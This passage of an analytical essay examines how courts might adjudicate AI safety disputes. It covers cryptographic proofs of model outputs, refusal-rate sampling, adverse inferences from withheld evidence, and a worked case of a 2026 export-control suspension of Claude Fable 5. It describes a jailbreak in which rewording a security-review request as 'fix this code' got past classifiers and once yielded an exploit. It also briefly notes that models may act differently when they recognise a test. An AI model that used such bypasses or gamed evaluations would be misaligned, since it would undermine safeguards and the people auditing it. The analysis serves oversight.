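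This overhead would be prohibitive for every reply in a popular chatbot, but a court could easily accept it for one test. A single H100 could prove 1,000 replies of the maximum length in about 2.6 hours, and the hospital could check them all in about five. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. At that speed, the same test would have taken more than a year and a half.

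FlashProve is still a prototype. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports a limit of 1,024 tokens per request, which is only several hundred words. That may be enough for one banned question and a short answer, but not for a model breaking into a network over thousands of commands. The proof would also cover only what the model wrote, so the parties would need separate proofs for any filters and other evidence of what happened on the network.

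Claude helped to build FlashProve. Because Claude's design choices can be hard to audit, the team wrote computer-checked proofs of the system's main guarantees. But Anthropic does not promise that the technical paper, the formal proofs and the running code all match. For a court, the program that checks FlashProve's proofs matters most, because a correct checker will reject a false result even if the proving program is faulty. The developer has more reason to worry about the proving program, because a bug there could leak information about the model's weights.

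The code is public, so a neutral expert could audit it, but suitable experts may be scarce. For example, Alessandro Chiesa and Giacomo Fenzi sat on the panel that reviewed Anthropic's lattice results, but they also co-wrote FlashProve. In a Ukrainian report on FlashProve, Sizov (2026) wrote that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory planned to deploy it.

### One test, from commitment to verdict

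If a later version of FlashProve could handle the withdrawn model and its filters, the hospital's test might go like this:

1. The developer commits to the version that customers used, before anyone writes the test.
2. Both sides contribute to a pool of 50,000 banned requests and agree on what counts as a usable answer.
3. Each side commits to a secret number. Both then reveal their numbers, and a public program uses the sum to pick 1,000 requests at random. Neither side can steer the draw, because each had to choose its number before seeing the other's.
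4. The developer runs each request once and hands over the replies with their proofs. Models choose their words partly at random, so the draw in step 3 must also fix those choices. Otherwise the developer could rerun a request until it got a refusal.
5. The hospital checks the proofs. Graders from both sides read the replies under the court's supervision, and a neutral grader settles disagreements.
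6. The judge compares the number of failures with a limit that the parties set in advance.

If the model refuses all 1,000 requests, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3 per cent, using the rule of thumb of three divided by the number of attempts. At that rate, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. One failure would raise the bound to about 0.47 per cent, and two would raise it to about 0.63 per cent. If the parties had agreed that the bound must be below 0.5 per cent, the developer would pass with at most one failure.

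The bound applies only to that pool, with one attempt at each request. At a rate of 0.3 per cent, 150 of the 50,000 requests would work, and an attacker who found one could keep using it. The bound is also much weaker for any small group of requests. If only 40 of the 1,000 tested requests concerned biological weapons and the model refused all 40, the upper bound for that subject would be about 7 per cent.

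### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof ties the answers to the committed file, but it cannot show that customers used the same file. Bamberger and colleagues say that link has to come from outside the proof, such as from a published hash, a contract, an auditor or a court order. The developer could establish it most convincingly by publishing the hash on the day it releases the model, before any dispute begins. If the model has never left the company, the court would have to rely on dated internal records and sworn testimony from engineers.

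For a model still in use, customers could ask for proofs of the replies they receive. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research group FAR.AI, describes proving which version is running as feasible with current methods. An auditor could then tell whether an earlier evaluation still applied. Because FlashProve can work on replies after the model has written them, a company could prove a random sample instead of every reply. Proving one in 1,000 would add about 7 to 9 per cent to the computing bill. If the company had secretly used a cheaper model for 1 per cent of a million replies, these checks would almost certainly catch at least one of them.

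A valid proof also doesn't show whether the test was any good. In the invented test of 20 networks, a perfect proof of every command would still have supported the misleading score of 14, because the model really did break in with the leaked passwords. Somebody has to examine the test's design, and a proof may make that less likely if it makes the score seem more certain than it is.

The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The parties could make the test harder to recognise by mixing banned requests with ordinary ones and copying the style of real users. Tlaie and Farrell argue that access to a model's internal workings can reveal dangerous abilities that depend less on the setting. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle cover an agreed measurement of those workings, but the parties would have to know in advance what to measure.

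Finally, the testers may not have tried hard enough, and a fixed list of requests cannot adapt to each refusal as an attacker would. A proof is therefore more useful for showing danger than safety. To make the test harder, the hospital's experts should first attack the model in an inspection under a protective order. They could then add their best methods to the pool before the draw. The proof would let a regulator check the score without entering the secure room.

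## Ruling when the evidence is never produced

An inspection or a cryptographic proof doesn't help if the party holding the evidence refuses to take part. The developer in the hospital's lawsuit might reject both, or an agency might succeed in keeping its test out of court, and the judge would still have to rule on the case.

| Choice | When an American judge can make it | Whom it tends to favour |
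|---|---|---|
| Decide on the remaining evidence | When enough remains for a fair hearing | Whoever has the better public evidence |
| Let the burden of proof settle it | When the remaining evidence leaves real doubt | The party that does not have the burden |
| Draw an adverse inference (a conclusion against the party that failed to produce the evidence) | When that party could have produced it and had no valid legal excuse | The party that asked for it |
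| Impose interim conditions | When the evidence may still arrive and waiting could cause serious harm | The accuser if the model is suspended, the developer if sales continue |
| Decline to decide | When secrecy prevents a reliable ruling | Whoever is content with things as they are |

Declining to decide favors whichever side benefits from the status quo, even if it may look neutral, because a suspended model stays off and a model on sale stays available. In the dispute over the A-12 stealth aircraft, each side kept the money it already had.

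### Who loses if the doubt remains

The hospital would normally have the burden of proof because it is suing. Under an approval system, the company has the burden instead. A drug company must show regulators that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, so it gains nothing by hiding its trials. Congress could write a similar law for advanced AI models, but judges have little freedom to impose that requirement themselves.

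The best argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that it has the model and can test it easily. But even an honest developer may be unable to prove that its model is safe, because no test can rule out every danger. One compromise is to divide the burden. The hospital would first have to produce specific evidence, such as a transcript in which a safeguard failed, rather than a vague accusation. Only then would the developer have to answer it from its own records.

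### From a missing jewel to deleted files

The adverse inference is at least three centuries old. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep took a jewel he had found to a jeweller, who removed it from its socket and refused to return it. The jury had to value a stone it could not see, so traders testified about the value of the finest jewel that would fit the socket. According to Legal Action Group's *Desert island judgments*, the Chief Justice told the jury to "presume the strongest against him" unless the jeweller produced the stone.

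The socket limited what the jury could presume, and other evidence should limit what a judge can presume about an AI model in the same way. If a developer hides the results of a hacking test, a judge might presume that the model broke into every network in that test, but not that it can design a pathogen.

American courts later applied similar reasoning to documents. In 1909 the Supreme Court let Arkansas enter judgment against a meat-packing company that had refused to produce papers, treating the refusal as an admission that its defence had no merit. Today a federal judge can respond to a broken disclosure order by treating disputed facts as established, excluding evidence, dismissing a claim, entering judgment or holding the party in contempt, according to Florida Justice's *FRCP 37 discovery sanctions*. So if the hospital's developer defied an inspection order, the judge could treat it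 as established that the safeguards failed too often.

Judges have less freedom when a party has lost electronic evidence. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), a commentary in the legal journal Judicature, explains that several appeals courts used to allow an adverse inference even if the party had only been careless. Since December 2015, the federal rules have required a finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence before allowing one. *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement* (Allman, 2024) calls this "specific intent".

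If an engineer carelessly overwrote the only copy of the disputed model, the judge could not tell the jury to assume the model was unsafe. But if the loss harmed the hospital's case, the judge could let the jury hear about the loss, or stop the developer from relying on its own scores for that version. The rule gives no remedy for files deleted before anyone could reasonably have foreseen a lawsuit. A developer that routinely erases transcripts after 30 days might therefore have nothing to produce and face no penalty.

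### Britain's naval orders and Canada's aircraft loans

International courts have few ways to force a government to produce evidence, so they rely more on inferences. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 sailors died. Britain sought damages, and Albania replied that the ships had violated its sovereignty by sailing there.

The International Court of Justice (1949) asked Britain for naval orders known as XCU, which a British report had mentioned. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about the orders. The court said it could not draw any conclusion from the refusal that differed from those it drew from the ships' conduct. The ships had sailed in line with their guns in the normal position, and had not opened fire even after the explosions. By fourteen votes to two, the judges found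 that Britain had not violated Albania's sovereignty on the day of the explosions.

Britain later released the orders. *The Corfu Channel Case* (Carty, 2004) shows that officials had withheld them because they feared losing the case, not for security reasons. Under the orders, the ships were to test Albania's reactions, and the navy had chosen targets to bombard if Albania opened fire. The Attorney General, Sir Hartley Shawcross, told the Prime Minister that disclosure would probably cost Britain its damages, and called withholding the orders "suppressing evidence".

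An adverse inference would therefore have correctly explained Britain's silence, but it might not have changed the result. The judges accepted that Britain could lawfully test Albania's attitude, and Carty thinks the deception was probably unnecessary.

Albania also had secrets, and nobody proved who had laid the mines. The court held that Albania's control of its waters did not by itself shift the burden of proof. But because Britain could not easily gather evidence there, the court let Britain rely more freely on inferences from known facts. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and in a test the court's experts ran on a moonless night, a blacked-out boat was clearly visible and audible from an Albanian lookout post. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and was responsible for the explosions.

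The International Court of Justice could excuse Britain's silence more easily because it had good evidence of how the ships behaved. A judge could look at the public record of a model that had been on sale for months, but a model that has never been released outside the company has no such record.

Fifty years later, Brazil accused Canada of illegally subsidising sales of regional jets. Canada refused to give a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel the terms of one financing deal, saying that Brazil had not yet made a basic case and that the panel's confidentiality rules were inadequate. The WTO's Appellate Body considered this refusal in *Canada: Aircraft* (1999).

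The Appellate Body rejected both excuses. A panel might need the evidence to decide whether Brazil had a case. Canada had also proposed the confidentiality rules itself, the panel had made only one change to them, and Canada asked for the same rules on appeal.

The Appellate Body held that governments have a duty to answer such requests, because otherwise one side could control the fact-finding. It described an adverse inference as a conclusion that panels may reasonably draw from the facts, including the refusal, and not as a punishment. It added that it "might well have concluded" that the missing terms would have hurt Canada. But the panel had declined to draw that inference, and the Appellate Body found no legal error in its decision. Canada won the point despite breaching its duty, because Brazil had not proved its case.

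Brazil remained free to complain again. It did, and in 2002 another panel found that some of Canada's aircraft financing was an illegal subsidy. The Appellate Body also advised panels to warn governments that refusing to produce evidence may lead to an adverse inference. A judge in an AI case should give developers the same warning, because some will produce the evidence once they know that withholding it could count against them.

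### When silence is bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains when buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news. He imagines a seller of closed boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller cannot lie but can be vague. If the seller promises "at least six" apples on the label, buyers should expect exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they should expect an empty box.

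The argument also works for AI safeguards. Imagine four developers whose safeguards fail on 1, 3, 5 and 7 per cent of banned requests. If all four stay silent, customers can only assume the average, 4 per cent, so the two best developers gain by publishing their results. Customers then assume 6 per cent for the other two, and the developer with 5 per cent publishes as well. Only the worst developer is left, and customers can infer from its silence that it is the worst.

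In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion about a salesman who can hide facts but not misstate them. He also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman shows the best ones, so the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Likewise, a judge who receives ten good benchmark scores out of 200 should assume that the other 190 are no better than the worst of the ten.

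These results hold only if the seller can disclose without expense or side effects, and the buyer can check what is disclosed and notice when something is missing. Disputes over withheld models rarely meet these conditions. An honest developer may stay silent because it wants to protect a trade secret, wants to avoid spreading a jailbreak, or never ran the test. A developer with bad results can give the same reasons.

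The table shows how much these excuses matter. All its inputs are illustrative, including the assumptions that 20 of every 100 disputed models are unsafe and that a court asks all 100 developers for evidence.

| What the court asks for | Refusals, unsafe models (of 20) | Refusals, safe models (of 80) | Chance that a refuser's model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full records, with no protection for secrets | 18 (90%) | 48 (60%) | 18 ÷ 66 = 27% |
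| A secure inspection | 18 (90%) | 8 (10%) | 18 ÷ 26 = 69% |
| Records that the law forbids anyone to disclose | 20 (100%) | 80 (100%) | 20 ÷ 100 = 20% |

Without protection for secrets, a refusal raises the probability of danger only from 20 to 27 per cent. If the court offers a secure inspection, of the kind lawyers already use for source code, a refusal raises it to 69 per cent. Only the second probability meets the standard of more likely than not. Developers with unsafe models behave the same way in both cases, but a refusal is more informative when inspection is secure because most honest developers no longer have a reason to refuse.

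Before drawing an inference from a party's failure to produce evidence, a judge should offer a safe way to disclose it and check that the terms of disclosure are reasonable. A developer's refusal to give a rival a copy of its weights reveals almost nothing about the model's safety. If the developer objects to one term of an inspection, the judge should ask what it would accept instead.

Nobody has measured the real refusal rates, and the result depends heavily on them. If 30 per cent of developers with safe models still refused an inspection, the 69 per cent chance of danger would fall to 43 per cent. The rates would also change once courts began to draw inferences from refusals, because some developers with unsafe models would accept an inspection and hope that the experts missed the problem. If only half of the developers with unsafe models refused, along with 10 per cent of those with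 safe models, a refusal would imply a 56 per cent chance of danger. The court would be less sure that a developer who refused had an unsafe model, but experts would inspect more of the unsafe models.

### A party that the law forbids to disclose

A developer may object that producing the evidence would be a crime punishable by prison. As the last row of the table shows, the court can infer nothing from a refusal if every developer in that position has to refuse.

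The U.S. Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Societe Internationale v. Rogers* (1958). A Swiss company wanted to recover more than $100 million in assets that the United States had seized as German property during the Second World War. A judge ordered it to produce its Swiss bank's records, but Swiss law made disclosure a crime. The company got permission to release over 190,000 documents and proposed that a neutral expert look through the rest, but the judge still dismissed its claim.

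The Supreme Court reversed the dismissal because the company had tried in good faith and could not do more. But it did not let the company benefit from the missing evidence. The company still had to prove that it was not an enemy, and the trial judge might be justified in drawing unfavourable inferences about particular events. Keeping the burden of proof on the company seems right, but an unfavourable inference makes sense only if the company could have disclosed more than it did.

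The government also alleged that the company had helped arrange the ownership of the assets to take advantage of Swiss secrecy. The U.S. Supreme Court left that accusation for the trial judge. A court should be equally wary of a developer that asks an agency to classify an embarrassing test. It should also expect the developer to seek permission to disclose, as the Swiss company did. A confidentiality agreement with a supplier is a much weaker excuse than a criminal law, because a judge can usually order disclosure despite the agreement.

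Ruling fairly is harder when the opponent imposed the secrecy. If an agency banned a model and classified the tests that supported the developer's defence, putting the burden of proof on the developer would let the agency win by classifying more. The agency should have to prove its case without relying on the developer's silence. Judges cannot easily go further and presume that the secret tests favour the developer, because in the B-29 case the Supreme Court overturned an award based on a similar presumption.

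### Interim conditions and the cost of a mistake

Sometimes the missing evidence is produced later. In the Swiss case, the courts twice postponed the dismissal so that the company could keep seeking permission. It had released about 63,000 documents by October 1953 and three times as many by July 1956. A deadline with a serious penalty can produce evidence that a simple request does not, though three years would be far too long to wait in a dispute over an AI model.

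A judge can issue a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until the case is decided. The party asking for one must show that it will probably win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest support it. In 2008 the Supreme Court lifted limits that a judge had placed on the Navy's use of sonar near whales, partly because it gave great weight to officers' views about training. A developer asking a judge to suspend a national security ban could expect similar deference to officials.

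A private party that wins an injunction normally has to post a bond, which can compensate the other side if the order turns out to be wrong, but the federal government is exempt. A developer whose model was wrongly suspended at the government's request could therefore lose months of sales with no bond to claim against.

An injunction can impose conditions on a model without shutting it down. The judge could order the developer to restrict the model to vetted customers, disable its use of hacking tools or keep full logs. The right condition depends on the alleged danger. Vetting customers may reduce deliberate misuse, but it would do little to stop a model from deleting files without permission.

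How cautious officials should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Wrongly blocking a model costs the developer revenue and deprives users of its benefits, which might include finding software flaws before attackers do. Wrongly allowing it could lead to thefts or deaths. People are likely to notice an attack that a model made possible, but not the flaws that a blocked model would have found, which may make officials too cautious.

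If *p* is the probability that the model is unsafe, *A* the harm from wrongly allowing it and *B* the harm from wrongly blocking it, blocking is better when *p* × *A* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the break-even probability is 50 per cent, which is roughly the ordinary civil standard of proof. If wrongly allowing the model is three times as harmful, the break-even probability is 25 per cent. Even the weak inference in the table, which raises the probability from 20 to 27 per cent, would then change the decision.

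The harm from wrongly allowing a model also depends on whether anyone can reverse the decision. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A judge might therefore reasonably let vetted customers use the model but forbid the developer to publish its weights on the same evidence.

A short suspension can be better than either final ruling. Suppose that wrongly allowing a model would cost $900 million, wrongly blocking it for good would cost $300 million, and suspending a safe model for three months would cost $25 million. At a 27 per cent probability of danger, the expected cost is about $245 million for allowing the model, $218 million for blocking it, and $18 million for suspending it, provided that an inspection in that time reliably settles the question.

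If the inspection never happens, the suspension can become a permanent ban that nobody has justified. The order should therefore set a date for the inspection and the consequences if either side prevents it. The suspension could end automatically if the government delays the inspection, and continue if the developer refuses reasonable terms.

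## A worked case: the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 without setting a date for an inspection or public conditions for lifting the controls. They lasted 18 days. Anthropic and the government ended the dispute by negotiating, so no neutral party decided whether the model was dangerous.

### From release to return

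Anthropic released one new model in two forms on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a few partners that defend important software, while Fable 5, which had the same weights but stronger safeguards, was released to everyone. The most important of these safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests about hacking or biology and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), breaking the hacking safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

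Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and its main cloud supplier, told the administration that Amazon researchers had got past those safeguards. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to check Amazon's findings, and the agency concluded that users could remove the safeguards, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*.

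On 12 June officials asked Anthropic to withdraw both models, and Lutnick's letter arrived at 5.21 that afternoon. According to News Times (2026), he required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but did not say why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Nolan (2026) described the episode as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide use.

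Anthropic sent senior engineers to Washington. On 26 June, Lutnick let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the controls later, the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

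### What each side says

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards normally blocked, and that Anthropic had not withdrawn the model when the order arrived, but they disagree about most of the rest.

| Subject | Administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| The release | Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released Fable 5 anyway | The government explicitly approved the release |
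| The warning | Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade the company | The government gave it 90 minutes and no details of the threat |
| The response | Dario Amodei, the chief executive, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | The company never refused to fix anything |
| The bypass | It opened the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5 | It revealed minor software flaws that other public models also find |
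| China | They suspected that a China-linked group had gained access | Officials never mentioned this when discussing the jailbreak |

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science and technology advisers, made the charge that Amodei refused in a public post, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Anthropic certainly declined to withdraw the model before the order arrived, but it is less clear that it declined to repair the safeguard. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company at first refused to do anything and dismissed the jailbreak as "not a real issue". A source close to the company denied any refusal. If the first source was paraphrasing, officials may have taken an argument that the flaw was minor as a refusal to fix it. Notes of the calls would settle most of this without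 any technical evidence.

Anthropic's claim of approval also needs checking. Two days before Axios reported that claim, a source close to the company had said only that the government knew the release date and did not object. Anthropic did know a jailbreak was possible, as charged, but it had said so publicly at launch. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that Anthropic's documents described a jailbreak that the UK AI Security Institute had built within hours.

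Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share details of those discussions. Administration officials made the claim about full hacking abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). The suspicion about China rests on one unnamed person quoted in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026).

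Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave the department's fullest public explanation in July. He told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to.

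CAISI's opinion is public only through two differing second-hand accounts. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". But according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official said that CAISI and the NSA had found Anthropic's first repairs inadequate. Both accounts could be true, since safeguards may withstand most attacks and still have a gap. CAISI's test report would show how large it thought the gap was, but according to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, officials had reportedly told CAISI that month to stop publishing its evaluations.

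### Did the bypass work?

The best public description of Amazon's paper comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs Luta Security. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had asked her to review it. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper.

Amazon's researchers collected open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. They asked Fable 5, Mythos 5 and an Opus model to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. When they wrote "fix this code" instead, it complied. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether a repair works. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Amazon was mainly worried about such demonstrations, called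 proofs of concept, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

Rewording the request got Fable 5 to help with code it had refused to review, so the bypass worked in that limited sense. Moussouris says this is not a bypass, because people who defend software find, fix and test flaws every day. Anthropic calls it a borderline case. The company had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it says the technique unblocked only one kind of work within that safety margin.

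This disagreement depends on what the safeguards were supposed to block. Anthropic published a detailed list in July: Fable 5 should help users fix simple flaws, may help them find flaws that other tools can find, and should not generate exploits automatically. By that standard, the repairs were acceptable and the single exploit was a failure. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on 12 June, mentioned the discovery of minor flaws but no exploit. Neither Moussouris nor Anthropic says how many attempts Amazon's researchers made, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate.

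### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Those that found the same flaws as Fable 5 included Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. All eight models that Anthropic named could also produce the exploit demonstration: these three, GPT-5.4, and Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

This is good evidence about Amazon's examples, although it comes from one of the parties. Dozens of security experts made the same argument in an open letter, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. But Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the paper. Anthropic also did not report how many tries each model needed or how many false leads it produced. A model that finds a flaw once in 50 tries is much less useful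 to an attacker than one that finds it every time.

Officials heard the comparison argument on 12 June and were not persuaded, according to Fortune (2026). They reasonably worried about what else the technique might unlock. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which scored far above Opus 4.8 on tests of writing exploits. An official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos.

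Easy examples cannot show whether the technique also works on hard ones. A better test would use 50 flaws that Mythos 5 can find and the best public model cannot. If Fable 5 found none when told to fix the code, its true success rate on such flaws would probably be below 6 per cent (three divided by 50). If it found 40, the officials' worry would be justified. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its account does not describe such a test.

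### Did the danger justify a suspension?

Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard elsewhere would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. Sacks replied that a bypass letting people operate a cyberweapon must be serious. Each side assumes an answer to the question about weaker models. Even if that question were settled, somebody would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

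Lutnick cited laws on technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. If the suspicion about China was right and a Chinese group had gained access, it would matter less that weaker models could pass Amazon's tests. Even then, the natural first step would be to find the group's accounts and close them. Anthropic had recently withdrawn Mythos from a foreign telecommunications company that the White House linked to the Chinese Communist Party, though the two sides dispute whether it took a threat of export controls to make Anthropic act.

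An order covering every foreigner, including Anthropic's foreign engineers, was very broad for either purpose. The government could have asked Anthropic to send all coding requests to Opus 4.8 while the two sides tested the bypass. Programmers would have lost the feature they valued most, but everyone else could have kept using Fable 5. This would not have addressed another reported worry about China, that someone would copy the model by collecting its answers.

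### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic responded to the episode by drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the previous one. Assessors score a jailbreak on four measures and add up the points. The last two columns below are illustrative judgements about Amazon's technique, not official scores.

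| Measure | What earns a high score | If Anthropic is right | If the officials are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes attackers far beyond their existing tools | Zero | High |
| Breadth | It works on many kinds of target or attack | Low | High |
| Ease of weaponisation | Attackers need little effort or skill with AI models | Medium, because of the manual steps | Medium or high |
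| Discoverability | It is public or very easy to find | High | High |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to use. The scale would therefore have reduced much of the June dispute to whether weaker models could do what the jailbroken model did. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale, CJS-4 for a public prompt that disables safeguards across many kinds of attack and CJS-0 for help with an attack that common tutorials already teach.

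The result can change even if the model does not. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before anyone else could find it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. An adjudicator would therefore have to specify both the model version and the date of the comparison.

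Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it, which guards against a developer explaining away a bad score. But the draft doesn't provide for a neutral assessor. Anthropic already uses similar language about its own models, and later reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

CNAS proposes another four-part scale, which adds a measure of whether a jailbreak keeps working through a long task. CNAS also wants CAISI and the NSA to reproduce every reported jailbreak and try it on models from across the industry. Those tests would have supplied the comparison that was missing in June, though both agencies belonged to one side of the dispute.

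### An agreement instead of a ruling

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The company says that what still gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and those requests go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

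False alarms can easily outnumber the attacks a filter stops. Suppose users send a million coding requests in a day, 100 of which use the technique, and the new classifier wrongly flags an extra 0.5 per cent of the others. It would stop about 99 attacks and 5,000 harmless requests, or about 50 harmless requests per attack. Moussouris complained in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the false alarms would fall on the people repairing software, while attackers could use other models.

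The official who spoke to Axios said that after CAISI and the NSA rejected the first changes, Anthropic made further changes, and the heads of various agencies gradually approved them. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had led officials to withdraw the controls.

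The new classifier does not show that the original flaw was dangerous. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to block the technique even if it thought the technique didn't matter, because each day of delay kept its best model off the market. The government approved a model with different safeguards, so its approval does not show that its first decision was wrong. Through joint testing, the two sides found a version they could both accept, but they could still disagree about the one released on 9 June.

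Without a ruling, other developers learned little about the standard. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 later went on general release even though the UK AI Security Institute had found jailbreaks potentially more severe than Fable 5's, according to Forkast. Officials may have had a good reason to treat the models differently, but they had published no criteria for checking it. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for a formal review process to replace case-by-case decisions. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reported that Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, called the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

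Four members of Congress, two from each party, had asked Lutnick many of the questions an adjudicator would need to ask. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) requested the test reports, the testers' identities, results for other models and the criteria for lifting the controls. The members offered to hear classified answers in private, but their letter, unlike a subpoena, could not compel a reply.

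### The same dispute under six procedures

The following replays are analysis, and their times are rough estimates. The replays assume that a court would take the case, which is doubtful because Congress exempted export-control orders from the usual review of agency decisions.

Suppose Anthropic sued and the government claimed the state secrets privilege over the NSA's tests and the intelligence about China. The judge might read them, but Anthropic's lawyers would not. The government would find it harder to withhold Amazon's paper, which Anthropic already had, unless Amazon had done the work for the government. It is still unclear whether the White House asked Amazon to test Fable 5. The dispute over secrecy could last from several months to several years. The judge would decide whether disclosure was dangerous, and might never rule on the bypass, the comparison with other models or the suspension.

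**A judge alone.** The Commerce Department could privately show the judge Amazon's paper, the NSA's findings, CAISI's results and the intelligence. On an emergency request, the judge might give a first ruling in two to six weeks. The ruling would probably address whether officials had adequate grounds for the suspension, not whether they were right about the bypass. A careful judge would ask whether anyone had tried the same prompts on other models, but no Anthropic engineer would be present to point out if the government's comparison was unfair.

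**A special advocate** would see the same secret file as the judge. Anthropic's engineers could explain Amazon's paper to the advocate beforehand, so the advocate would know what to look for in the NSA's tests. With a technical adviser, the advocate could help the judge assess the bypass and the comparison as well as the grounds for suspension.

The advocate could be especially useful on China. Anthropic kept Fable 5 users' data for 30 days, so it could check whether the group had used the technique if the gist included a date and an account. With only "a China-linked group" to go on, Anthropic would have almost nothing to search for. The earliest data could have expired around 9 July, long before a closed procedure as slow as LetterOne's would have ended, so the judge would need to order Anthropic on the first day to preserve it.

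Suppose a customer sued Anthropic for exaggerating Fable 5's safeguards. Under a protective order, the customer's outside lawyers and experts could read Amazon's paper, question its researchers about the manual steps, and run the June version of Fable 5 alongside the eight comparison models. The process might take two to four months, much of it spent arguing about the order's terms. The court could then answer the questions about the bypass and weaker models, at least on the unclassified evidence. The NSA's findings would stay out of the case unless the government agreed to share them, and a verdict for Anthropic would not lift the controls.

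A neutral panel of three experts with security clearance could study Amazon's paper, the government's tests and both forms of the model. They could also run the test on 50 hard flaws. Judging by the lattice and Skipjack reviews, this would realistically take two to five weeks if both sides cooperate. The panel would answer the first two questions and leave the decision about the suspension to officials.

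Choosing the members would be the hard part. Moussouris had the right expertise and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, but Anthropic had chosen her as a reviewer, and within days she was campaigning against the controls. She would be a good witness for Anthropic, but the government could fairly object to her as a neutral member.

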